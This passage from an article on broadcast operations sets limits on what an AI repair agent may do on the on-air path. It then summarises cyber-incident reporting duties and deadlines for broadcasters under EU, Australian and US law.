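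An agent can still help with repairs by diagnosing a fault and proposing a remedy, rebuilding a function that is running only in preview, or trying a repair on a copy. On the on-air path, it could have a short list of easily reversed actions, such as moving a function to a spare server, with one attempt before it has to call a person. A fixed script could do many of these without a language model. Restarting switches, changing the clock and altering permissions or monitoring should stay off the list. The crew should switch off all automatic repair when it suspects an attack, because the attacker may be causing the faults deliberately and each repair may destroy evidence.

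### Who must be told, and how soon

Broadcasters have fewer duties to report cyber incidents than their public role might suggest, because several of the reporting laws are aimed at companies that carry signals or make equipment. The deadlines below come from the main rules as adopted, so a channel should have a lawyer check the current text in each country where it operates.

| Law | Who has to report | Deadline | Where a broadcaster falls outside |
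|---|---|---|---|
| EU, NIS2 Directive | Operators in listed sectors, after a significant incident | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | Making and scheduling programmes is not a listed sector |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, after a severe incident or when someone exploits a flaw in their product | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours | Software that a broadcaster makes only for itself |
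| Australia, Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Those responsible for critical broadcasting assets | 12 hours for a significant impact on availability, 72 hours for lesser incidents | The definition concerns transmission, so a studio may not count |
| US, Emergency Alert System rules | Stations and other participants that find they sent a false alert | 24 hours | A hijacked picture without a false alert |

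NIS2 covers providers of public electronic communications networks, and EU law counts radio and television broadcasting networks as communications networks. A company that runs transmitters may therefore have to report an incident even if the channel it carries does not have to. The directive also covers many cloud and managed-service providers, which could include the company hosting an orchestrator. National laws can go further than the directive, so a broadcaster may have duties in one member state and none in another.

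Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer has 14 days to deliver a final report once a fix for an exploited flaw is available. It must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this, so a channel that wants to be told within a day needs a deadline in its contract.

Some rules that are not in the table can also apply to a broadcaster. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A leaked contact list of interview guests could be a reportable breach. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and creating a single place for reporting under several EU laws. In Australia, most businesses with a turnover above three million Australian dollars must report a ransom payment within 72 hours.

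In the US, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 creates a wider duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. Tsipursky points to a separate FCC rule on accessible emergency information, which includes a requirement that closed captions and emergency information not block each other. The Polish captions may not count as closed captions because they are embedded in the video image, but they could hide a warning just as effectively.

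If the phrase at 20:31 came from a guest's remark and nobody broke in, most of these rules would probably not require a report, though viewers could still complain to the broadcasting regulator. The channel may need days to find out whether this is what happened, but the shortest reporting deadline is 12 hours. The rules allow for this uncertainty in early reports. Under NIS2, for example, the operator has to indicate in its first warning whether it suspects a malicious act, but doesn't have to prove one.
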